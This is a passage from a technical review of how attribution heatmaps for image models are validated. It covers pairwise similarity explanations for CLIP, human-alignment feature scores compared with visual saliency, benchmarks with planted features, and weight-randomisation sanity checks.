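On the X-rays, a classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an overall accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It made no errors on scans from one large American collection. On scans gathered from many other sources, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases (only about 10 of 25 scans). These figures are consistent with the heatmaps but don't show that the annotations caused the errors, because the two collections also differ in other ways.

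All of these tests measure classification. Covering the logo in one of two truck photographs and recalculating their similarity would test the heatmaps more directly.

### Second-order attributions for CLIP

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended integrated gradients to pairs and tested the result by deletion. If $f(x, y)$ is the similarity of two inputs and $r_x$ and $r_y$ are uninformative baselines, such as a black image and an empty caption, they start from

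$$f(x, y) - f(r_x, y) - f(x, r_y) + f(r_x, r_y)$$

This expression removes whatever either input contributes without the other. The network encodes the two inputs separately, so the expression splits exactly into terms for pairs of features:

$$A_{ij} = (x - r_x)_i \left( \sum_k J^x_{ki}\, J^y_{kj} \right) (y - r_y)_j$$

$J^x_{ki}$ is the gradient of the $k$-th number in the embedding of $x$ with respect to feature $i$, averaged along a straight path from the baseline to the input, and $J^y_{kj}$ is the same for $y$ and feature $j$. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out that BiLRP also multiplies two such matrices but computes them with its layer-by-layer rules. The values $A_{ij}$ add up to approximately the similarity if the baselines are uninformative, meaning that every similarity involving a baseline is close to zero.

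Moeller and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on the image patches and left the caption unchanged. They compared their method with a pairwise version of Grad-CAM (Interaction-CAM), a simple model fitted to masked inputs (InteractionLIME), and direct products of patch and word vectors. The areas under the curves, which are comparable only within a column, were:

| Method | OpenAI's CLIP, deletion (lower is better) | OpenAI's CLIP, insertion (higher is better) | Fine-tuned CLIP, deletion | Fine-tuned CLIP, insertion |
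|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order attributions | 16.33 | 24.43 | 65.94 | 113.35 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 83.43 | 86.48 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 91.39 | 80.21 |
| Products of hidden vectors | 20.91 | 20.60 | 88.88 | 87.53 |
| Products of final vectors | 23.97 | 16.24 | 101.35 | 69.01 |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 85.04 | 85.18 |

Only the second-order attributions were clearly better than a random order. Multiplying the final vectors did worse than random, although this is much the same calculation as the decomposition for averaged embeddings. This is probably because CLIP's vision transformers take the image embedding from a class token instead of averaging the patches, so these products are not parts of the score.

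The method also works for two images, but Moeller and colleagues show only examples of this. Their deletion results apply to images paired with captions. They computed the attributions for a late hidden layer rather than for the pixels, and they caution that the maps are not guaranteed to be faithful.

### Masking one image or both

Masking methods also work for similarity scores. *Why do These Match?* compared masking one image with masking both. On fashion photographs, RISE, which averages scores over random masks, had a deletion area of 46.8 when only one image was masked and 50.6 when both were (lower is better). On animal photographs, masking both did better, with an area of 73.8 compared with 74.9 for masking one.

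Masking both images can produce confusing results. Suppose a model scores two shirts as similar if both have a certain button or if neither does. Covering the button on one shirt lowers the similarity, but covering it on both restores it. A method that averages over all these cases may miss the button's effect.

Comparing the cases separately solves this problem. If $s$ is the similarity, the interaction between region $i$ of image $x$ and region $j$ of image $x'$ is

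$$I_{ij} = s(x, x') - s(x_{-i}, x') - s(x, x'_{-j}) + s(x_{-i}, x'_{-j})$$

This is large and positive for the two buttons. Removing the regions' final vectors from the dot product of averaged embeddings gives exactly $a_i \cdot b_j / nm$, that pair's term in the decomposition. A deletion curve that removes patches from only one image does not test these individual links, because it depends only on how the map ranks that image's patches.

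### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, estimate interactions from many random masks. Each patch or word stays visible with probability $p$. They then fit a formula that predicts the similarity from the set $M$ of visible parts:

$$\hat{s}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

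The method, called FIxLIP, returns a value for each part and each pair of parts, including pairs within the same image. The fitted values are weighted Banzhaf interactions, a concept from game theory. A higher $p$ hides less of each input, so the masked inputs look more like the ones the network was trained on.

Pairs of regions within an image can capture the effect of embedding length. In the angler example, the trout picture is fixed and a blank photograph scores 0. The face alone scores 0, the fish alone scores 1 and both together score 0.32. The formula fits these scores exactly if the face has the value 0, the fish has 1 and the pair has −0.68. A method that returns only pairs across the two images cannot represent the −0.68, because it belongs to a pair within one image.

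Baniecki and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 images with captions, removing patches and words together. Because these parts can interact, the best set of ten may not contain the best set of nine, so they searched for a good set of each size instead of using a single ranking. FIxLIP found the sets that mattered most and also sets whose removal raised the similarity. The second-order attributions of Moeller and colleagues did poorly, which Baniecki and colleagues attribute to their lack of values for single parts and for pairs within the same input. The test favours FIxLIP because FIxLIP learns from masked inputs of the same kind.

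### Concepts instead of regions

In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) score visual properties such as stripes or necklines. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few learned directions, and treat each direction as a concept. To measure a concept's importance, they subtract it from one embedding, then from the other, and add up the two drops in similarity. The method returns a ranked list of concepts, and a heatmap can show where each one appears.

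One method deletes a concept from an image's embedding instead of masking pixels in the image. On collages of four small pictures, this kept the altered embeddings closer to those of real images than any of six pixel-masking methods did, in all six networks tested. Removing a concept that two collages shared lowered their cosine similarity in 91% to 95% of pairs. This shows that the concepts affect the similarity score, but it doesn't show which pixels produced the concepts.

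Roberts and colleagues prove that, for the dot product, the importances add up to exactly twice the score if the concepts reconstruct both embeddings perfectly. The proof does not cover the cosine, because removing a concept changes the embedding's length. For the cosine, they trained a linear regression to predict the score from the importances. With 1,500 concepts, the regression explained 94% of the variation, compared with 74% for a gradient method. With 2,000 concepts, it did worse than always guessing the average, probably because it had only 2,400 training pairs.

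### What pairwise maps add and what they cost

Summing a pairwise table over the regions of one image gives an ordinary heatmap of the other. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes the same relationship for second-order integrated gradients. The heatmaps can't be used to recover the table, because many different tables have the same totals. If two photographs each show a dog and a ball, their heatmaps may highlight all four objects whether the network matched dog with dog or dog with ball.

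Baniecki and colleagues measured this difference with collages of four photographs and captions that named up to four of the objects. The score was the share of attribution that linked each word to the right photograph, or counted against a wrong one. With one object named, Shapley values, which score parts one at a time, scored 0.70 and the pairwise version scored 0.83. With four, Shapley values scored 0.37 and the pairwise version 0.86, while a random map would score 0.25. The second-order attributions of Moeller and colleagues reached 0.92 despite their poor deletion results, so a method can link the right parts and still predict the effects of removal badly. The test requires links by design, so it is weak evidence about which kind of map better shows a region's total effect.

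For averaged embeddings, scoring pairs of regions takes almost no computation beyond one run of the network per image. An ordinary relevance map needs one backward pass, but BiLRP needs one for each number in the embedding, which means 2,048 per image for the ResNet-50 that Stylianou and colleagues used. BiLRP's results for an image can be reused when comparing it with any other image. Second-order attributions need a backward pass for each number at each of about 50 steps along the integration path.

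The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of regions. An image with 196 patches and a caption of 30 words or word parts have 226 values for single regions but 25,425 for pairs. Two such images have 76,636 pairs, of which 38,416 link a patch in one image to a patch in the other. Baniecki and colleagues used about two million similarity scores for each explanation, while ordinary heatmap methods take about a second. They saved time by encoding each masked input only once and comparing every masked image with every masked caption, so 1,000 of each give a million scores from 2,000 encodings. For larger inputs, they first score the parts one at a time and then estimate pairs only among the top 72. This leaves 2,556 pairs but can miss parts that matter only in combination.

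## Which regions matter for human comparisons, and how well visual saliency predicts them

People and models can rate two images as similar for different reasons, so a heatmap of a model's similarity score does not show which regions matter to people. Truong and colleagues looked for those regions indirectly, by identifying the feature maps that help a network agree with human similarity judgements and then locating where in each image those maps respond. They found that visual saliency predicts these locations fairly well for photographs of animals, but much less well for most other subjects.

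### The alignment importance score

The study uses 720 photographs in six categories of 120: animals, fruits, vegetables, furniture, transport and a mixed set that includes faces and outdoor scenes. In earlier research, people had rated the similarity of every pair of photographs within each category (7,140 pairs per category). Truong and colleagues compared these ratings with similarities from VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps. They used one copy of the network trained on ImageNet and another trained on Ecoset, a collection built around categories that matter in everyday life.

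The alignment importance score (AIS) of a feature map is the drop in agreement with people when that feature map is switched off:

$$\text{AIS}_k = \rho(Z, H) - \rho(Z^{(\neg k)}, H)$$

Here $H$ contains the human judgements, $Z$ contains the network's cosine similarities for the same pairs, and $Z^{(\neg k)}$ contains the similarities without feature map $k$. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, depends only on the order of the pairs.

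Suppose people rate a truck as most similar to a bus, then to a car, a sled and a boat, and the network gives the same order. The correlation is 1. If switching off the network's wheel detector moves the sled above the car, the correlation falls to 0.8, so the detector scores 0.2. If switching off a detector for metal surfaces lowers all four similarities but leaves their order unchanged, it scores 0, even if it contributes a lot to the similarities.

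To make a heatmap for one photograph, Truong and colleagues remove each feature map from that photograph only and recompute its similarities to the other 119. They set negative scores to zero, rescale the rest to add up to 1, and use them to weight the photograph's feature maps:

$$L_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\max(0, \text{AIS}_k)}{\sum_m \max(0, \text{AIS}_m)}$$

The design follows Score-CAM, which weights feature maps by their effect on a class score.

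### Testing the scores on new judgements

To test whether the scores reflected more than noise in the ratings, Truong and colleagues computed them from 80% of the pairs in each category. They added feature maps one at a time, from the highest score down, and kept the set that agreed best with people on those pairs. On the remaining 20%, this set predicted people's judgements better than the full set of 512 feature maps did, in all six categories and with both copies of the network. In six of these 12 cases, the chosen set contained fewer than half of the feature maps.

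The same photographs appear in both parts of the data, in different pairs, which makes the test easier. When each photograph could appear in only one part, the pattern was the same but weaker. The improvement also depends somewhat on the details of the analysis. In a 2024 conference version, which used a different correlation measure, Truong and colleagues found no improvement for transport and vegetables with the ImageNet network. But the method improved predictions with every other network design they tried, including one trained without class labels.

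This validation supports the scores for whole categories, but the heatmaps use separate scores for each photograph. Those scores come from only 119 judgements, and nobody tested them on new judgements. The scores are also tiny, rarely exceeding 0.001 for any feature map when averaged over the photographs in a category. A few feature maps, however, mattered much more for some photographs than for others. Because the weights always add up to 1, a heatmap can look just as vivid when its feature maps hardly affect the agreement.

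A feature map's importance depends on what people are comparing. Feature maps' importance scores for fruits and vegetables were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.67 in the ImageNet network and 0.48 in the Ecoset network. For most other pairs of categories, the correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2, so in these pairs a feature map's score for one category poorly predicts its score for the other.

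### How much the heatmaps depend on the network

Both copies of VGG-16 processed the same photographs, and the human judgements were the same, so the heatmaps should agree if they showed only what matters to people. The median correlation between a photograph's two heatmaps was 0.80 for animals, 0.73 for fruits, 0.64 for transport, furniture and the mixed set, and 0.56 for vegetables. Outside the animal category, about 10% of photographs had a correlation below 0.2.

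The heatmaps tended to differ more when one of the networks was unsure how to classify the photograph, but the relationship was weak (the strongest correlation, for fruits, was −0.34). Truong and colleagues recommend making heatmaps with both networks and carefully checking photographs where the heatmaps disagree. Heatmaps that agree may still be wrong, because both networks may lack a feature map for something that people use.

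The alignment scores also differ from explanations of the network's classifications. For 57 animal photographs that VGG-16 classified correctly, Truong and colleagues compared each feature map's alignment score with its Score-CAM weight. The correlation averaged 0.28 and ranged from 0 to 0.64. This suggests that different features matter for naming an animal and for comparing it with others. However, some of the difference probably comes from the methods, because Score-CAM tests whether the area that a feature map marks is sufficient, while the alignment score tests whether the feature map is necessary.

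### Predicting the heatmaps from visual saliency

Truong and colleagues computed visual saliency with TranSalNet, a network that predicts where people will look in an image. They used their own heatmaps as targets, keeping the top 40%, 30%, 20% or 10% of pixels. For each target, they varied the threshold on the saliency map from the 1st to the 99th percentile and plotted precision against recall.

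With the loosest target and a strict cut on saliency, precision was high for animals and between 0.6 and 0.8 for the other categories. The base rate for this target is 0.4, so precision for the other categories was only 1.5 to 2 times chance. With the strictest target, saliency predicted the important pixels poorly for every category except animals. These results come from the ImageNet network, and the Ecoset network gave a very similar pattern.

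For fruits, the strictest saliency threshold was not the most precise. At the 99th percentile, only the most salient 1% of the image remains, often a single small spot, so one misplaced peak can reduce an image's precision to zero. The most salient spot in a fruit image seems to predict the heatmap less well than the wider salient area.

### Relative risks read as precisions

In a second comparison, Truong and colleagues cut both maps at the same level and calculated the relative risk, which is how many times likelier a salient pixel is to be important than a non-salient one. The averages sound high, but the corresponding precisions are modest. The table converts the results for the Ecoset network (the ImageNet network's averages over all photographs were slightly lower, at 12.1, 7.6 and 6.2):

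| Category | Relative risk, top 5% | Top 10% | Top 15% | Precision at most, top 5% | Top 10% | Top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 30.8 | 17.0 | 12.7 | 62% | 65% | 69% |
| Mixed set | 17.3 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 48% | 53% | 61% |
| Fruits | 9.9 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 34% | 45% | 52% |
| Transport | 7.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 29% | 39% | 48% |
| Vegetables | 6.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 25% | 35% | 42% |
| Furniture | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 24% | 36% | 44% |
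| All | 13.0 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 41% | 48% | 55% |

Even on the most favourable reading, the average precision at the top 5% was 41%, so more than half of the pixels in the top 5% for saliency were outside the top 5% for importance. The true average is probably lower, because the relative risks vary so much between photographs. If they were log-normally distributed, as positive quantities with a few very high values often are, the average would be about 30%.

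Animals raise the average considerably. Without them, the mean relative risk at the top 5% would be 9.5, which corresponds to a precision of at most 33%.

Some of the overlap may arise only because people tend to look at the centre of the image, where the heatmaps also often mark part of a fruit or vegetable. Truong and colleagues compare the relative risks only with the chance value of 1, not with a central baseline.

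The 2024 conference paper reports relative risks of 13.1, 8.8 and 7.0 and calls the match between the heatmaps and saliency a "strong correspondence". The relative risks hardly changed in the later versions, but Truong and colleagues added the precision-recall curves and dropped the word "strong". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

### The truck and the monkey

The two maps sometimes coincide almost completely, as they did for a photograph of a bison, and sometimes do not overlap at all. In a photograph of a truck, the salient part is a banner of colourful peppers, but the heatmap marks the area around the wheels. Truong and colleagues find this reasonable because the lower part of a vehicle helps to distinguish trucks, cars, buses, motorcycles and trains. In a photograph of a monkey, the face is highly salient but not important for the agreement with people. Truong and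 colleagues chose the truck and monkey photographs as extreme cases, so these examples do not show how often a complete mismatch occurs.

They don't explain the monkey's heatmap. One possible reason for it is that most animals have a face, so having one does little to determine which animals a monkey resembles. *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs* (Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about features that all members of a category share. But the alignment heatmaps of some other animals do mark the face, so this is at best part of the explanation.

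Another method provides a little evidence that human comparisons involve more than the most noticeable object. The thesis *Analyzing the effect of human alignment using Bilinear Layer-wise relevance propagation* used BiLRP to study networks adjusted to match human similarity judgements. The adjustment often increased the relevance of the background by roughly 5–10%. These results are attributions, so they would also need a removal test.

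### From feature maps to image regions

The study, including its truck example, does not directly support the conclusion that people rely on wheels when they compare vehicles, or the conclusion that saliency maps fail to show what a model uses.

The saliency maps are TranSalNet's predictions of where people look, not the output of an attribution method applied to VGG-16. Low precision therefore means that eye-catching areas predict the alignment heatmaps poorly, but it is not evidence that attribution maps are unfaithful. Testing faithfulness would require computing an attribution map for VGG-16's similarity scores and measuring how those scores change when regions of the same photographs are removed.

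The alignment score also applies to a whole feature map, and the heatmap only projects it onto the image. Switching off a feature map removes its responses everywhere in the image. If one feature map responded to both wheels and round headlights, its score would not show which mattered, and the heatmap would mark both. The heatmap also depends on the strength of the activations. If two feature maps had the same score, but the activations of one reached 10 and those of the other only 1, the first would dominate the heatmap, although removing either one would reduce the agreement by the same amount.

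Truong and colleagues did not check the heatmaps by covering image regions. For the truck, one could cover the wheels, recompute the photograph's similarities to the other 119, and see whether agreement with people falls more than it does when an equally large part of the banner is covered. They avoided masks because the results depend on mask size and sweeping a mask over every pixel takes a lot of computation. These are good reasons not to produce every heatmap with masks, but checking a finished heatmap takes only a few.

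Even a successful check would only show that the network agrees with people. To find out whether people rely on the wheels, researchers would have to hide the wheels and collect new ratings. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) similarly mask images according to networks' attribution maps and test humans and macaques on them. This shows which network and attribution method come closest to biological vision.

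### Image masking with brain recordings

Two earlier studies did remove image regions, but they used brain recordings instead of similarity judgements. Tarigopula and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They calculated how similar a given brain area's responses to different images were, and compared these similarities with those from VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. They then moved a mask across one image and recorded how much masking each position reduced the agreement between network and brain.

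In the paper's example, a brain area responds only to faces, and five of ten images contain a face. The network and the brain area both group those five together. If a mask covers the face in one of them, the network groups that image with the five images without faces, and its agreement with the brain area falls. If the mask covers something irrelevant, the agreement doesn't change.

Before making the heatmaps, Tarigopula and colleagues reduced the network to the features that best matched each brain area. Only in the reduced network did masking the sky in an outdoor photograph strongly affect the agreement with the ventral temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects. For an area that responds to places, the full network's heatmap marked a face as important, but the reduced network's did not. These are single examples, and the underlying agreement was weak. On held-out images, the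 correlation between network and brain averaged 0.08 over eight brain areas before the reduction and 0.13 after.

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning of Neural Activity and Visual Features*, compared the effects of removing image regions with people's eye movements. Six people looked at 2,000 photographs from 40 classes while an EEG cap recorded electrical activity from the scalp and an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers trained two networks, one for images and one for EEG recordings, to give matching embeddings to a photograph and the brain activity it evoked. They then set square patches of each photograph, 3 to 65 pixels wide, to zero and measured how much the match declined. For comparison, they gave photographs with the same patches removed to an ordinary classifier, Inception-v3, and measured the drop in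 its log-probability for the correct class.

The table gives two measures of how well each map predicted gaze. The first is the map's average standardised value at the points where people looked, and chance is 0. The second is the probability that such a point has a higher value than a point where people looked in another photograph. Chance is 0.5, and a map gains nothing by favouring the centre.

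| Map | Value at gaze points | Gaze points against those from other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal on the match with EEG | 0.942 | 0.643 |
| Effect of removal on the classifier | 0.495 | 0.532 |
| SALICON, a gaze model | 0.728 | 0.678 |
| SalNet, a gaze model | 0.618 | 0.637 |
| Recorded gaze itself | 3.042 | 0.939 |

The classifier's result is the most direct evidence on how functional importance relates to visual saliency, because it combines a removal test with recorded gaze. The regions that affected the classifier's answer predicted gaze only slightly better than chance on the second measure. This may be partly because patches of zeros can disturb a network whatever they cover, which would make the importance map noisy.

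The EEG result is harder to interpret. The EEG-based method beat both gaze models on the first measure but did not beat SALICON on the second. Palazzo and colleagues also showed all the photographs of a class in one block, so the EEG network could have learned slow changes in the recording instead of responses to the images. To test each class, they used networks retrained on the other 39 classes, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

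### Visual saliency inside networks

A network can also respond to salient areas without its answer depending on them. In *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced*, Opiełka, Loke and Scholte (2024) used 1,150 photographs to test whether images with similar saliency maps also produce similar activations in a network. They used the contrast-based saliency maps of Itti and colleagues, which involve no gaze data. The relationship was stronger in ResNets than in vision transformers. In the early layers of ResNets trained with CLIP's method, it was negative, which they interpret as suppression of salient information. However, this correlation compares whole photographs, so it cannot show how much any salient region affects the output.

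Their second experiment altered the images by pasting a small picture near the edge of each photograph, covering 10% of its area. The pasted picture either stood out or blended in, and its content was either similar to the photograph's or very different. Pictures that stood out disturbed the internal representation of saliency more in ResNets trained to classify objects than in the smaller vision transformers.

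The effect on classification was much smaller. Opiełka and colleagues counted an answer as correct if one of the network's five most probable classes matched an object in the photograph. In the four networks for which they report accuracy, it started at about 42–44%. Adding a conspicuous picture with similar content changed it by at most 0.5 percentage points, while adding an inconspicuous picture with different content lowered it by 1.5 to 5.7 points. The added picture's content therefore affected accuracy more than its conspicuousness did.

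In one example with elephants, Grad-CAM marked a conspicuous pasted picture more strongly than an inconspicuous one, yet the classification was still correct. Opiełka and colleagues caution that accuracy may underestimate the conspicuous picture's influence, because that picture also showed elephants and a network that relied on it would still have answered correctly.

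## Classification tests in which the role of a region is known

Researchers can avoid the kind of ambiguity in Opiełka and colleagues' elephant example by arranging the data, or the network itself, so that they know in advance which region matters. They can then score attribution maps against a known answer. The hard part is making sure that the network uses the intended region.

### Planted objects and artefacts

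Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early test called BAM. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields, so that every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy did not fall. A good attribution map should therefore mark the dog much more strongly for the object network than for the scene network.

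Yang and Kim also adjusted a dog-like patch until adding it to a scene left a network's output almost unchanged. In over 80% of images, most methods, except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, gave the area much more attribution once the patch was added. Yang and Kim count these as false positives, but an unchanged output doesn't prove that the attribution is wrong. Adding a third ear to the ear detector would leave its output at 1, and integrated gradients would give each ear a third of the output instead of a half. That split is reasonable, because any one of the ears would be enough to produce the output.

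Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, wanted a stronger guarantee that a network uses the planted region. They took photographs of pairs of bird species and reassigned the labels at random. They chose one of the two new labels and altered a region in every photograph with that label, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness. The birds no longer carried any information about the label, so a network could beat 50% accuracy on new photographs only by using the alteration.

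Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and examined the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. Almost all of the attribution should have fallen in the regions where alterations could occur. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best but placed only 69% of its attribution in these regions, which covered 40% of the image on average. The maps also tended to show the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use either to tell the two classes apart.

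### Accurate networks that ignore a planted object

Adding an informative object to an image doesn't force a network to use it if something else in the image is equally informative. Zhang and colleagues showed this while developing AttributionLab. They trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left corner, and the other had a round shape in the centre and another near the lower right corner. The network classified both images correctly, and it still did so when shown only the shapes near the corners. When shown only the central shapes, it did no better than chance.

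An attribution map that marked the central shapes would have matched the planted answer but been wrong about what the network used. Training on only two images is an extreme case, but the problem is general because many networks can reach the same accuracy using different evidence. Zhou and colleagues' random labels rule out evidence outside the altered region, although they don't determine which pixels inside it a network uses.

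### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand. Its task is to name the most common colour in an image with four coloured patches on a dark background. The network has to recognise exact colours using only the operations of an ordinary convolutional network, including $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. For whole numbers, the following function is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise:

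$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

Subtracting two of these functions gives a detector for a single number $N$:

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For $N = 5$, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1, so only 5 produces a 1. A pixel has the colour $(R, G, B)$ if all three of its values match:

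$$C(r, g, b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

Three matches give 1, and two or fewer give 0. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour and use that count as the colour's class score. Every pixel of the winning colour therefore raises that colour's probability, every pixel of the other patch colours lowers it, and the background has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues added extra channels to imitate trained networks, which can react unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs. These channels switch on wherever a pixel has neither a patch colour nor the exact background colour, and they feed into the count through random connections. The background is a very dark grey, with a value of 20 in each colour channel, so a black pixel disturbs the network even though it looks almost the same to a person.

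### How the main methods scored

Zhang and colleagues scored the maps by soft precision and soft recall, which weight each pixel by its attribution. A method passed if the harmonic mean of the two (F1) reached 0.5.

| Method | Precision and recall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, ignoring signs | Both high | Passed |
| DeepSHAP, counting signs | Both low | Failed |
| Integrated gradients or occlusion, with black | Low precision | Failed |
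| Integrated gradients or occlusion, with the true background colour | Much higher precision | Passed |
| LIME | Depends on how it divides the image | Passed or failed |
| Grad-CAM, positive evidence only | High recall, precision reduced by blur | Passed |
| ExPerturb, positive evidence only | High recall, low precision | Passed |
| IBA, positive evidence only | Both high | Passed |

DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP that works backwards through the layers, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. ExPerturb searches for a small region that preserves the output, and IBA limits how much information can pass through an internal layer. Zhang and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, ExPerturb and IBA with a smoothed target because these methods produce smooth maps by design.

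Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with a dark grey one that looks nearly identical. With a real network, nobody knows which baseline is right. LIME was similarly sensitive to how it divided the image into segments. It failed with one standard segmentation algorithm and passed with a newer one, the Segment Anything Model, probably because the newer model's segments followed the coloured patches more closely.

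If a method fails this test, that proves it can be unfaithful for at least one network of ordinary design. Passing is weaker evidence that a method is faithful, because few real networks do anything as simple as counting colours.

### Deletion and insertion against the known answer

The same network can test the removal tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by their F1 scores and again by deletion and insertion curves, then calculated the rank correlation between the results:

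| Setting | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Colour counting, with disturbance from unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Colour counting, without the disturbance | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Counting white pixels on black | 0.94 | 0.98 |

When unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the known answer. Even the deletion result of 0.47 is weak, because a random ranking of eight methods would reach it more than one time in ten. Both tests replaced pixels with black, which this network isn't built to handle, so each replacement changed the output for a reason unrelated to the pixel's importance.

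The exact correlations are uncertain. Recalculating them from the paper's printed rankings gives −0.36 and −0.19 with the disturbance and 0.76 and 0.67 without it. The target also appears to have changed between the two settings, from positive evidence only to all relevant pixels. In both the reported and recalculated figures, agreement is poor when the replacement is unfamiliar and better when it is familiar.

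Besides the unfamiliar colours, basing the deletion curve on probability may also be a problem. The class scores are pixel counts, so if the network uses them unscaled, a lead of ten pixels gives the winning colour a probability of over 99.9%. Removing one of its pixels would then hardly change the probability, although every pixel is equally important in the known answer. A deletion curve based on the class score might agree better with that answer.

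The high correlations for white pixels are weaker evidence than they appear. The network outputs the remainder after dividing the count by a fixed number, so the usual curves make little sense. Zhang and colleagues instead counted how many of the removed or restored pixels changed the output, which is the same as counting the white ones among them. This measure already uses the known answer, so agreement was almost guaranteed.

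### Randomising the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced a test that erases what a network has learned. The test replaces trained weights with random ones, in one layer or in a growing number of layers, and compares a method's saliency maps from before and after. If the map stays the same, the method can't show what the network learned.

Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (which combines it with Grad-CAM), barely depended on the weights, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Adebayo and colleagues also compared trained networks with networks trained on shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed both checks.

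Many researchers went on to use the test to rank methods, with a larger change counting as better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which tends to do poorly on the test. When they randomised the weights, the maps from guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP changed less than those from gradient methods. Yet the same methods did substantially better than the gradient methods when they replaced highly ranked patches with blurred copies and measured the drop in the model's output.

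One reason for the discrepancy is that noisy maps score well. The test often uses a measure of image similarity called SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about 0, so their similarity is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are themselves rather noisy, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

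Randomising the later layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations tend to remain influential. Suppose half of the inputs to a unit are at least ten times as large as the other half. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that with random weights, the small inputs have at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the large ones. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past the randomised layer unchanged, so the class scores can remain similar.

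The result can depend on the task too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version. However, Kavak and Wachinger found that guided backpropagation's maps barely depend on the class, so passing doesn't make it a good explanation.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the network's behaviour changes, but they would use the test only to establish whether there is any effect. Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two fixes. Smooth MPRT averages over noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise on the score. Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex a map becomes after all the weights are randomised, instead of comparing maps for similarity. Hedström et al. developed both further in *A Fresh Look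 at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

Recent results still depend heavily on the choice of similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of a network left the pixel ranking of one method's maps almost unchanged (rank correlation about 1.00), but SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the maps from a trained and a randomised transformer, but an overlap of 0.109 between their top 10% of patches, which is about chance level. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when their peaks are in different places. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections and compares the maps' pixel rankings and edge directions.

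### Suppressors

Even when we know which region carries the information about the label, a network may also use other regions. When Zhou and colleagues brightened part of a photograph, a network had to judge whether that part was brighter than it should be. The unaltered surroundings are unrelated to the label, but a good network might use them for comparison because they show how bright the photograph is overall. Some of the 31% of SHAP's attribution that fell outside the altered regions could therefore be correct.

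The surroundings would be a suppressor in this case. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest example. Let $s$ be the signal that a model should recover and $d$ an unrelated disturbance, and suppose that the model receives

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

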